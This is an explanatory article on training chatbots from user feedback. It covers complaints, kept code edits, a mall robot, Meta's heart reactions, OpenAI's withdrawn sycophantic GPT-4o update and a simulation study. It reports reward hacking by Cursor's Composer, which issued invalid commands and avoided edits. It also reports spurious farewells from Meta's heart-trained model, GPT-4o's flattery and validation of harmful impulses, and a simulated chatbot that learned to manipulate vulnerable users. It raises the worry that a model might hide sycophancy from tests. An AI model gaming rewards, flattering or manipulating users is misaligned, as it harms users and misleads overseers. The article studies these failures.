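| Reward model without the profile | 47.9% | 77.0% | 64.4 |
| Reward model with the profile | 51.3% | 77.9% | 64.3 |

Most of the improvement did not depend on the users' complaints. On WildChat requests, training on answers written without the complaint raised the win rate by 13.8 points, and using the complaint added another 5.7. On the two general benchmarks, using it added about one point or less. This would make sense if complaints mostly reveal personal preferences, which general benchmarks don't measure. Ten people preferred the model trained on rewrites to the original Llama 72.6% of the time, but they did not compare it with the version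 trained without complaints.

The method also relied heavily on filtering. Jin and colleagues used reward models to remove low-quality data, including rewrites that scored below the original reply. Without this filtering, the gain on WildChat requests fell from more than 20 points to 2.5.

In a separate test on mathematics, simulated users pointed out the step that contained a mistake but did not correct it. Training on the rewritten solutions raised Llama's average score on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. The complaints in this test were always justified because they came from human annotations of each step.

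A more recent method does without the rewrite. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the follow-up message to score each token of the original reply:

score = ln(P(token | conversation, follow-up) / P(token | conversation))

Suppose a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to "Is water wet?", gets "YES, water is wet" and replies "I said YES or NO only." The researchers show the model this complaint and recalculate the probability of each token in its original answer. If the probability of continuing after "YES" falls from 50% to 5%, the score is ln(0.1), about −2.3, and training makes that continuation less likely. If the user's next message is about something else, the probabilities barely change and the model learns almost nothing.

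Training on 14,000 WildChat conversations modestly raised Qwen3-8B's scores, from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval and from 83.9% to 85.0% on IFEval, a test of following instructions. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot distinguish a helpful correction from an attempt to steer the model toward unsafe behaviour.

### Kept edits in a coding assistant

Programmers also show what they think of a suggestion by keeping or deleting it. In March 2026, Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, described training its Composer model on these reactions and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that in A/B tests users kept 2.28% more of the model's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The assistant also became 10.3% faster, which may explain some of the drop in complaints.

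Reward hacking appeared twice. Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer could avoid a penalty on a difficult task by issuing one, and training encouraged this. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid commands as failures. Later, Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward didn't penalise Composer for code it hadn't written. The number of edits fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks easier to detect than a simulation does, but Cursor caught this one by monitoring the model's behaviour.

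### A robot with three definitions of success

Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026), in *What you reward is what you learn*, compared three rewards on the same talking robot. They placed Sota, a 28-centimetre humanoid that gives directions, in a Japanese shopping mall for 12 days. It could speak slowly, normally or fast, and give concise or detailed answers, which made six styles. A separate run of about 480 encounters used each definition of success:

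- User rating: the visitor gave the conversation at least 6 out of 7 on a tablet.
- Closure: the conversation ended with thanks or a goodbye.
- Turns: the visitor and the robot each spoke at least twice.

Under Chai's continuation label, by contrast, a chatbot's final "Goodbye!" counts as a bad reply, because the user writes nothing after it.

The researchers used an algorithm called Thompson sampling to choose a style for each encounter based on the successes and failures so far, without retraining the robot's language model. For each style, the algorithm randomly draws a plausible success rate from a range that narrows as data accumulate, then uses the style with the highest draw. It therefore uses successful styles more often but still occasionally tries those with few trials.

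The table gives each style's success rate and the number of encounters in which the robot used it.

| Style | User rating | Closure | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, concise | 40.9% of 44 | 33.3% of 96 | 59.6% of 198 |
| Slow, detailed | 48.7% of 39 | 0% of 9 | 25.0% of 8 |
| Normal, concise | 63.3% of 98 | 39.2% of 148 | 55.6% of 99 |
| Normal, detailed | 60.8% of 240 | 36.2% of 105 | 50.0% of 18 |
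| Fast, concise | 37.5% of 16 | 38.6% of 114 | 44.4% of 27 |
| Fast, detailed | 55.8% of 43 | 0% of 8 | 59.8% of 117 |

With user ratings as the reward, the robot spoke at normal speed in 70% of encounters. With turns as the reward, it mostly used slow, concise speech or fast, detailed speech. Closure as the reward slightly favoured concise speech at normal speed, but four styles had success rates between 33% and 39%, and chance could easily produce differences that small.

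Song and colleagues suggest that detailed answers prevented a clean ending, which would explain the two rates of 0%. But those rates come from nine and eight encounters. Each style started with five trials in this run, and a style with a true success rate of 37% would fail all five about one time in ten. The algorithm rarely tries a style again after such a start, so it may not correct an estimate that was low by chance.

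The researchers also ran a trial in which the robot chose styles at random, using each one 72 to 78 times, and they measured all three kinds of success. Fast, concise speech scored highest on ratings and closure, and fast, detailed speech scored highest on turns. Fast, detailed speech reached closure in 47% of encounters, and slow, detailed speech in 29%. Normal, concise speech, the style favoured in the closure run, had the lowest closure rate at 24%.

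Most of the random trial took place on holidays, when the mall had different visitors, so it does not refute the main results. The robot settled on different styles under different rewards, but the three runs also involved different visitors, and each reward had only one run. Some of the differences in style may therefore have come from the visitors or from chance events early in a run.

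## Heart reactions at Meta AI

Users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can press and hold a reply to add a heart. Unlike a follow-up message or a kept edit, a heart only serves to tell Meta or the chatbot that the user liked something. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict hearts, used it to train the chatbot, and tested the result on real users.

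### The argument against paid annotators

Paid annotators usually follow guidelines written by researchers, so a chatbot trained on their choices learns what the researchers thought to ask for. Han and colleagues at Meta argue that this approach fails when a chatbot has a huge audience with varied goals and values. They want to train on feedback from that audience, although they concede that a heart reaction is only a proxy for satisfaction.

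The researchers found that replies with high predicted rates of heart reactions also tended to get high helpfulness scores from a reward model trained on annotators' choices. They did not test whether annotators and users disagree about the same replies.

Another Meta team had some success with annotators. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team trained chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators, who ranked replies by how engaging they were. In week-long A/B tests, seven of eight new versions increased engagement, by up to 19.4% on one measure. Other changes, such as image generation, contributed to these gains, but annotators can apparently predict some of what users respond to if asked about engagement.

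The people who give hearts are also an unrepresentative sample. Users heart only about 0.1% of Meta AI's replies, mostly in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing.

### Choosing a reaction by its link to retention

Han and colleagues wanted a reaction that was common enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and related to long-term satisfaction. To check the last of these, they compared users' reactions on their first day with whether they were still active 8 to 14 days later. They used a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of staying change with each reaction. (The odds are the chance of staying divided by the chance of leaving.)

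The last column of the table applies their results to a user who would otherwise have a 20% chance of staying.

| Reaction on the first day | Change in the odds of staying if 10 percentage points more replies receive it | Chance of staying, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Heart | +8% | 21.3% |
| Thumbs-up | +5% | 20.8% |
| Thumbs-down | −7% | 18.9% |

Hearts had the strongest positive link, so the researchers chose them. They also liked the encouraging tone of the replies that received hearts, and they admit that choosing a signal often begins with "vibes".

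These correlations do not show that users stay because of the replies they heart. A friendly person with plenty of free time may give more hearts and come back more often, whatever the chatbot writes. Han and colleagues controlled for how many prompts each user sent on the first day and how often they generated images. These controls account for some of the difference between light and heavy users, but not for differences in temperament or in what people wanted from the chatbot.

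*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts, many from companies such as Netflix, Google and Meta. The experts broadly agreed that such correlations are likely to be biased, because active users both react more and stay longer. In a 21-month advertising experiment on Pandora, a music service, estimates from observational data were often wrong and sometimes had the wrong sign.

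The experts preferred to use past experiments to check whether changes that raised a short-term measure also raised the long-term one. Chai's retention experiments came closer to this because they assigned users at random.

A biased proxy can still lead to good decisions, and two organisations at the workshop reported that theirs did. But once a company tries to raise the proxy, it can stop predicting the outcome the company cares about. One participant gave the example of a company that finds a correlation between engagement on day 7 and on day 60, and then sends a notification every seven days. Day-7 engagement goes up, but it no longer predicts day-60 engagement as it did. Similarly, people may give a heart and return because a conversation helped them, but a chatbot that gets better at collecting hearts may not be more helpful.

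### Training the reward model

In a random sample of a million replies, only about 1,000 would have a heart, so a model could be right 99.9% of the time by always predicting no heart. Han and colleagues therefore built a training set of a million examples in which 10% had hearts. This makes the predicted probabilities too high for ordinary traffic, but it should largely preserve how replies rank by their likelihood of getting a heart, and training depends on that ranking.

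The reward model, called P[Love], was a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. It estimated the probability that a reply would get a heart, based on the reply and up to ten turns of the preceding conversation. On 5,000 later conversations its AUROC was 0.85, meaning it scored a random reply with a heart higher than a random reply without one 85% of the time.

That figure is less impressive than it looks, because the two replies come from different conversations. A model could score well by recognising the kind of conversation in which people give hearts, without being able to tell which of two replies to the same message is better. Nie and colleagues found this problem in their own models of user reactions. The balance of positive and negative reactions differed between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could predict reactions from the type of request.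 Their models also relied too much on how satisfied the user seemed in earlier turns.

Han and colleagues ran a small experiment on this problem, using the helpfulness data from HH-RLHF. They kept one reply from each pair and labelled it good or bad, so that no two examples shared a conversation. A reward model trained on these single replies was only 3% less accurate at ranking pairs than one trained on full pairs, and the gap shrank with more data. But the labels came from raters who had compared two replies, and people who give hearts have not made that comparison.

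### Predicting heart rates for ten models

The reward model was good at predicting which version of the chatbot would receive more hearts. Han and colleagues took ten versions that Meta had already compared in A/B tests, had each one answer the same 10,000 prompts, and averaged the predicted probability of a heart for each version. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the frequency of hearts observed in those tests.

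With only ten models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.8 to 0.99, but even 0.8 is strong. Using the same prompts for every model also removes the differences between conversations that make the AUROC hard to interpret. The researchers suggest using the score to block releases that users would like less, alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. They write that the score alone would give too much weight to a positive tone.

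None of the ten models had been trained to raise the predicted rate of heart reactions. The result therefore shows that the reward model can predict the effects of ordinary changes, but it may be less reliable once a chatbot learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

The researchers caution that other signals may be much harder to predict, especially very long-term ones such as retention. A developer might train on hearts for this reason, but the same difficulty makes it hard to check whether doing so improves retention.

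### Mixing hearts with helpfulness and safety

Han and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three tasks: helpfulness, safety and hearts. Each task had its own prompts and reward model. The helpfulness and safety tasks had weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The heart task had a weight of 0 in the baseline model, 0.1 in the "moderate" model and 0.3 in the "aggressive" one.

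They used a method from an earlier Meta paper, Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Perfect Blend*. For each prompt, it works as follows:

1. The chatbot writes several replies, in this case four.
2. The method discards any that break a set rule or have drifted too far from the starting model.
3. The task's reward model picks the best of the rest.
4. The chatbot trains on that reply, with more weight if it scores well above a baseline answer.

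The updated chatbot then writes the next set of replies. Like Chai, Meta uses best-of-N sampling, but Chai used it only to choose which reply to show. At Meta, each round of training starts from a model that earlier rounds have changed, so the effect can build up over thousands of steps. Meta's method trains only on the winning reply, whereas DPO also uses a rejected one.

Xu and colleagues separated the tasks because a single mixture of rewards suits some prompts better than others. A score weighted 90% towards helpfulness and 10% towards harmlessness may work for ordinary requests but reward a dangerous answer to a harmful request. They also included a user engagement task, in which annotators liked or disliked the chatbot's replies.

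Training on heart reactions as a separate task has a disadvantage. Only the heart reward model scored replies in that task, so a reply could score well without being helpful. The helpfulness task could discourage such replies only indirectly, through its effect on the chatbot, which was learning from both tasks.

Safety was a known problem because people rarely give a heart to a refusal, even a justified one. Filtering out examples that rewarded unsafe behaviour helped only slightly, so the researchers left them in and relied on the safety task to compensate.

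### The A/B test

Meta randomly assigned users to one of the three models and recorded hearts on at least a million prompts for each model. The table converts the paper's confidence intervals into changes relative to the baseline rate of 0.1%. Helpfulness is the average score from the helpfulness reward model.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the heart task | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
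| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| 95% confidence interval | – | +0.7% to +18.7% | +18.7% to +37.4% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Unnecessary refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The aggressive model clearly received more hearts per reply. The moderate model's 9.7% gain is less certain. Han and colleagues treated every prompt as independent, although one user can send many prompts and give many hearts, so the true confidence intervals are probably wider than reported. A standard error only 10% larger would make the moderate model's gain statistically insignificant.

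The paper reports a helpfulness loss of 4% for the moderate model and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret, since only differences between scores matter in a Bradley-Terry reward model. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reply with the baseline's average score would beat one with the aggressive model's average score about 56% of the time, and one with the moderate model's about 52% of the time. Users might not notice so small a loss in one reply, but it is real, and the paper's introduction overstates the result when it describes helpfulness and safety as maintained.

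The most visible change was that replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks. Their average length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Warmth may be part of what people want in those conversations, so some of the gain could be a real improvement.

However, the test measured hearts per reply, which can rise without anyone giving more hearts. If people give one heart at the end of a good conversation, a chatbot that ends conversations after eight replies instead of ten raises the rate by 25%. The trained models tended to end conversations, so shorter conversations may explain part of the gain. Hearts per user would have been a better measure.

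Han and colleagues did not report whether more users came back. A rise of 10 percentage points in the rate of heart reactions was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. Even if that link were entirely causal, the aggressive model's increase from 0.1% to 0.128% would improve the odds by only about 0.02%.

### "Bye, sending love!"

People often give a heart as they leave a conversation, and in the training data a reply containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average reply to receive one. A farewell is a good reply to someone who is leaving, but the reward model learned to give farewells high scores more generally, and the chatbot learned to write them to users who weren't leaving.

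In one example, a user greeted the chatbot in the middle of a conversation. The baseline model asked whether the user wanted help or a chat, while a reply predicted to be more likely to get a heart reaction said it had been nice chatting and wished the user a wonderful day. The aggressive model sometimes said goodbye several times in a row, most often when the user's messages were unclear. When one user typed gibberish, it answered each message with another farewell. Nie and colleagues found that chatbots tend to copy the style of their earlier replies, which may explain the repeated goodbyes.

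Both models trained on hearts also ended their replies with about half as many follow-up questions. This could be a bigger loss than the extra goodbyes. If someone says they are having a bad day, asking what happened may help more than a list of resources, but users rarely give a question a heart. Nie and colleagues saw a similar pattern with thumbs-up, which users tended to give to a final answer but not to the clarifying question that made it possible.

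Training on heart reactions can reward a chatbot for sending users away, while training on Chai's continuation label can reward it for trying to keep users who want to leave.

The word "bye" itself probably accounts for little of the 28% gain. The share of replies containing it was only about 2 percentage points higher for the aggressive model than for the baseline. If those extra replies were still twice as likely to get a heart, they would raise the overall rate by only about 2%. Other farewells, shorter conversations and the warmer tone must explain most of the rest. Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only in the aggressive model, because the moderate one did not repeat its goodbyes. But the moderate model used "bye" nearly three times as often as the baseline and asked half as many questions.

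The reward model was also poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones. People give hearts to answers they believe are correct, but they may not have checked them. A friendly wrong answer could therefore score higher than a plain correct one, and nothing in the heart task corrected for this. The researchers concluded that P[Love] was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

### Rewarding hearts only when a reply is helpful

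Han and colleagues proposed, but did not test, giving the heart reward only to replies with a high helpfulness score. Suppose a user writes "hello" and the chatbot can reply "Hi! What's on your mind?" or "Bye, sending love!" In the heart task, the goodbye wins if it is predicted to be more likely to receive a heart. Adding a helpfulness score to the heart reward might not prevent this, since a large advantage in hearts could outweigh the loss of helpfulness. With a minimum helpfulness score, the goodbye would get no reward here but could still get one when the user is leaving.

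There is evidence for this approach from maths and programming. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, trained models to give answers that were both correct and short. When they simply added the two rewards, a 4-billion-parameter model learned to write a bare guess of about nine tokens. It solved 22% of problems within four attempts, compared with 63% when they rewarded only correctness. Their alternative gives no credit for a short answer unless it is also correct:

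reward = C × (1 + λS) / (1 + λ)

C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, S is 1 for a short answer and 0 for a long one, and λ sets how much brevity matters. With λ = 1, a wrong answer gets a reward of 0, a long correct answer 0.5 and a short correct answer 1. With this reward, the model solved 58% of problems and its answers were 44% shorter than with the correctness reward alone.

Giving brevity a weight of only 0.1 did not prevent the collapse. In another test with a smaller model, lower weights only delayed it. This is a reason for caution about Meta's solution of choosing a lower weight for hearts. The exact condition also matters. A rule that rewarded only answers that were both correct and short failed because it gave no credit for long correct answers.

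*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning, also reports that rewarding good behaviour only when the answer was correct stopped reward hacking, but that the model must meet this condition often enough to learn from the reward. If hearts count only on helpful replies, they have almost no effect when hardly any reply counts as helpful.

The method may work less well for conversation. A program can check a maths answer, but Meta's helpfulness score is a prediction, which a chatbot could learn to exploit. Among replies that pass the minimum, the reward would still favour cheerfulness over a useful question, and the method would catch factual errors only if the helpfulness model did. Because annotators' choices trained the helpfulness model, their preferences could also rule out replies that users like. This conflicts somewhat with the argument that annotators do not represent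 users, although it may be sensible for annotators to set a minimum standard and for users to choose among the replies that meet it.

Nie and colleagues gave user reactions a smaller role. They tried several models, including one that predicted heart reactions, and concluded that such models were unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, partly because people often react at the end of a conversation, when flattery and farewells are common. They used only the models that predicted a thumbs-up or a continued conversation, to help rank replies for fine-tuning. Annotators' choices remained the main reward, but these could be over-optimised too. The reward model trained on user traffic scored one new version's replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, yet in the A/B test one engagement measure barely changed and the other fell by 2.9%.

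## Thumbs-up data and return visits: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. Like Meta with its heart reactions, OpenAI had trained on a one-click signal, but it released the result to all ChatGPT users, about 500 million people a week. OpenAI used their reactions both as a reward in training and later as evidence when deciding whether to release the update.

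### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. When one user jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT answered that the plan "has potential".

By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the wording. In that version, the old prompt included the instruction to "match the user's vibe", and the new one replaced it with instructions to be direct and avoid "ungrounded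 or sycophantic flattery". A new prompt can take effect within hours because it doesn't change the trained model. On Monday 28 April, OpenAI began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI published two explanations that week. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The second, published on 2 May, described several causes.

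### The thumbs reward in training

OpenAI trains its models with reinforcement learning on a mixture of rewards. Different rewards measure whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published guide to how its models should behave), and whether users like it. The weight of each reward affects what the model learns.

The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The other changes included fresher data and better use of memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so in general.

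Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but their effects could add up. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the primary reward scores a frank reply 0.2 points above a flattering one. A thumbs reward that raises the flattering reply's relative score by 0.15 points wouldn't reverse the order by itself, nor would another change that raises it by 0.1. Together, they would put the flattering reply ahead by 0.05. OpenAI usually tested many small adjustments separately and then combined them, so it could easily miss such an effect until the end.

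In this example, removing either change would let the frank reply win again, so it makes little sense to ask what percentage of the flattery came from thumbs data. OpenAI could have learned more about the real model by retraining it with one change left out at a time, but it reported no such test and called its conclusions an "early assessment". How much thumbs data contributed is therefore unknown, although Semafor's *ChatGPT's latest model 'noticeably more sycophantic'* (2025) and other press coverage mainly blamed the buttons.

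### Earlier training on users' choices

Earlier versions also showed some sycophancy, which the thumbs reward added in April cannot explain. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic. One of these was the March version, which OpenAI had just restored. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) explain in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, an investigation for *The New York Times*, that OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding.

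ChatGPT also sometimes shows users two replies and asks them to pick one, and it did this millions of times a day. According to *Wall Street Journal* reporting reproduced by Low (2025), in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, OpenAI trained GPT-4o on these choices under the internal name LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Each choice compares two replies, whereas a thumbs-up rates only one. Training on these choices can still encourage flattery if users tend to pick the more flattering reply.

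People who worked on GPT-4o told the *Journal* that early versions that were trained heavily on user signals hardly improved on internal tests of science and reasoning. The same versions did far better than expected in anonymous tests on Chatbot Arena. Some employees warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe.

### The decision to release "HH"

Before the April release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the experts who tried the model felt that its behaviour was slightly off. None of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, so it had to weigh the good results against a few people's impressions. OpenAI relied on the results and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

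Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a more detailed account, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of them anonymous. Engineers had made many versions of the update and narrowed them down to a handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. Four employees said that in the A/B test, users preferred the replies of a version later known as "HH" and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure at the company.

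OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which handles ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH. One member said the team found that it too readily prolonged conversations and validated users in exaggerated terms. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. These accounts seem to conflict with OpenAI's statement that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, unless the discussion took place outside the formal review.

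The A/B test was a weak check on the training because both relied on some of the same evidence. OpenAI lists thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns among the things it measures in such tests. If training rewards flattery because users give it a thumbs-up, a test that counts thumbs-up will show an improvement. The testers' impressions were valuable because they came from people other than the users whose ratings were used in training.

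Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, suggested another reason why the test misled the company. Fortune quoted Piper's guess that people prefer flattering answers when comparing two replies but hate constant flattery. This would explain a good result in side-by-side choices, but it fits less well with the employees' account that users of HH also returned more often. Those users might have tired of the flattery later, or the people who complained on social media may not have been typical.

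### How return visits shape a model without being a reward

Neither of OpenAI's explanations mentions return visits as a training reward, but return visits could still have influenced which version of the model OpenAI released. A company that releases whichever version brings the most people back favours any trait that makes people return, even one it has not measured. Chai's best-of-N selection worked similarly, but on individual replies rather than whole models.

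Suppose a company tests five versions of a model whose return rates are drawn at random from a bell curve. On average, the highest of the five rates will be 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. If the correlation between flattery and return visits across versions is 0.5, the winner will also be about 0.58 standard deviations more flattering than the average version. If each winner becomes the starting point for the next five versions, and these vary as much as before, five rounds will raise flattery by about 2.9 standard deviations.

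The correlation is invented, and the real effect may have been much smaller. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, but it has not said how much weight it gave return visits when choosing them.

Selection shapes a model's behaviour less precisely than training does. It cannot produce behaviour that none of the candidates has, and a single choice among five versions conveys far less information than millions of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In April 2025, however, the candidates came from a training process that already rewarded users' approval, so selection probably favoured the same behaviour as training.

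Engagement measures can also affect which training methods a company keeps using. OpenAI's staff could see on internal dashboards how much GPT-4o contributed to daily user numbers. The people who spoke to the *Journal* said the model's success with users led engineers to keep training updates with user signals, despite the earlier warnings. A company can therefore truthfully say it does not train on engagement, even when engagement has helped decide which data it trains on and which model it releases.

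### Changes at OpenAI and the defence of thumbs data

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would let problems with personality, reliability or deception block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its review process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and planned to let volunteers try some updates before release. It said it would revise how it used feedback in training to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

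Tests for sycophancy may also miss its less obvious forms. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Goldman that trying to train sycophancy away may instead teach the model "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious".

OpenAI kept using thumbs data, reasonably arguing that the signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Another reason to use the data is that users have often tried out an answer that a paid rater would only read. The argument is weaker for a thumbs-up, which may only mean that the reply was pleasant, and even a thumbs-down can be a reaction to bad news.

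In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it described as "less effusively agreeable". Many users found GPT-5 cold, and their complaints led Altman to restore GPT-4o for paying subscribers. The April rollback had also responded to users' complaints, but those were about too much warmth. The loudest complaints may well have come from different people each time.

### Time spent, daily users and later targets

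OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people do what they came to do, and that a shorter visit is often a sign of success. The company also pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as evidence that ChatGPT is useful. It added reminders to take a break during long sessions.

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), which announced plans to show advertisements, repeated part of this: "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." A columnist at Advisor Perspectives (2026) thought this promise would be harder to keep than those about labelling advertisements and protecting users' data. The promise does not cover return visits. In Chai's month-long test, the label that lengthened conversations most was the least effective at improving retention,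 so a company can pursue retention without optimizing for conversation length.

OpenAI reportedly did have internal targets related to return visits. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told employees that the new, safer chatbot was not connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Such a goal gives managers a reason to prefer the version that more people come back to, though it is not a training reward and the company could also meet it with faster replies or new features.

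In December, Altman declared a "code red" and asked for "better use of user signals". He gave first place on Chatbot Arena as an example of what this should achieve. According to Low's reproduction of the *Journal* article, Altman believed that OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of such training and could now benefit from it. The company had also adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence. A spokeswoman said it balanced this feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing.

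OpenAI also missed a larger target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). ChatGPT had 900 million in February 2026 and reached a billion by the end of July, according to 문's *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성* (2026).

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) gave low use as a reason, with only 0.1% of users still choosing the model each day, and said that feedback from people who liked its warmth had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model*, a *Wall Street Journal* article carried by To Vima, reports that officials said in internal meetings that they had found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm.

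Legal proceedings continued after the model was retired. A California judge had decided to combine 13 lawsuits over suicides, suicide attempts, mental breakdowns and a killing involving ChatGPT users. In July 2026, Digitalic's *Sycophancy* (2026) reported that the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, were taking the question of sycophancy before a jury. Raine had begun discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March 2025, so the case also concerns ChatGPT's behavior before the April update that OpenAI withdrew. Some users still complain of flattery in newer models, though a reporter's five informal tests for TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* did not support their complaints.

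### Long-term satisfaction and dependence

OpenAI's main remedy for short-term feedback was to measure satisfaction over a longer period. This should help with flattery that people enjoy at first and later resent. It may not help when people become dependent on a chatbot, because dependent users also keep coming back and may say they are satisfied.

Shortly before the April update, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published research on emotional use of ChatGPT, which is introduced in OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). The researchers surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that, on average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This is a reason not to treat frequent use as proof of benefit, though it does not prove that heavy use harmed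 them, since lonely or troubled people may use a chatbot more.

Users can be strongly attached to a model without being harmed by it. More than 20,000 people signed petitions in response to GPT-4o's retirement. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the *Journal* that the model had talked him out of a suicide attempt and later helped him repair his relationship with his parents. A measure of long-term satisfaction would count Estrella as a success, perhaps rightly, but it would also count someone who returned every day because the chatbot confirmed a delusion.

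Rare harms are also difficult to see in an average. After the release of GPT-5, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and that 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Of 800 million users, 0.07% is 560,000 people, but in an A/B test with 100,000 users it is about 70. If a new version doubled that number to 140, the average rating would barely change, and if those people used the chatbot more often, the return rate would rise slightly. To notice the problem, OpenAI would have to look for signs of distress in the conversations, which it was not yet doing when it tested HH. It has since begun to search for discussions of suicide and self-harm.

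## Simulated users whose approval can be gamed

OpenAI changed several things at once in the GPT-4o update, so the episode could not isolate the effect of training on users' approval. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had already studied this effect in a simulation where approval was the only reward. The chatbot learned to manipulate the few users who rewarded manipulation, while treating everyone else normally.

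### The training loop

The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 openings for conversations, such as a message from a man who keeps failing to quit smoking. Each round of training had four steps:

1. The chatbot answers thousands of these openings. In two of the four settings, a user simulator writes back and the chatbot answers again.
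2. A language model playing the user rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up, and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. The chatbot trains on these marks with KTO, and the updated chatbot starts the next round.

Out of 1,600 conversations, for example, 100 would get a thumbs-up, 100 would get a thumbs-down and the other 1,400 would get no feedback. The researchers used ratings as an intermediate step because real users leave most replies unmarked, and the simulators were bad at imitating this. They repeated the loop until the ratings stopped rising and kept the highest-rated version, as a company probably would.

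KTO does not seem to have caused what followed. Early experiments that fine-tuned the chatbot only on the best conversations gave similar results, though more slowly and less reliably.

### What the chatbot learned in each setting

In the therapy setting, users describe a problem such as gambling, drug use or violent anger, and want to hear that they can carry on. In the booking setting, the chatbot tries to reserve a flight or a restaurant table with a tool that always fails, and the user can't see the failure. In the political setting, users ask questions that reveal their own views.

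In the advice setting, an undecided user asks whether to do something risky, such as skipping medication. A second model estimates how likely the user is to go ahead, and a random draw based on that estimate decides whether they do. Users who go ahead enjoy it and tend to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The rating resembles an outcome signal because it depends on what the user does, but it reflects only the first, pleasant consequence.

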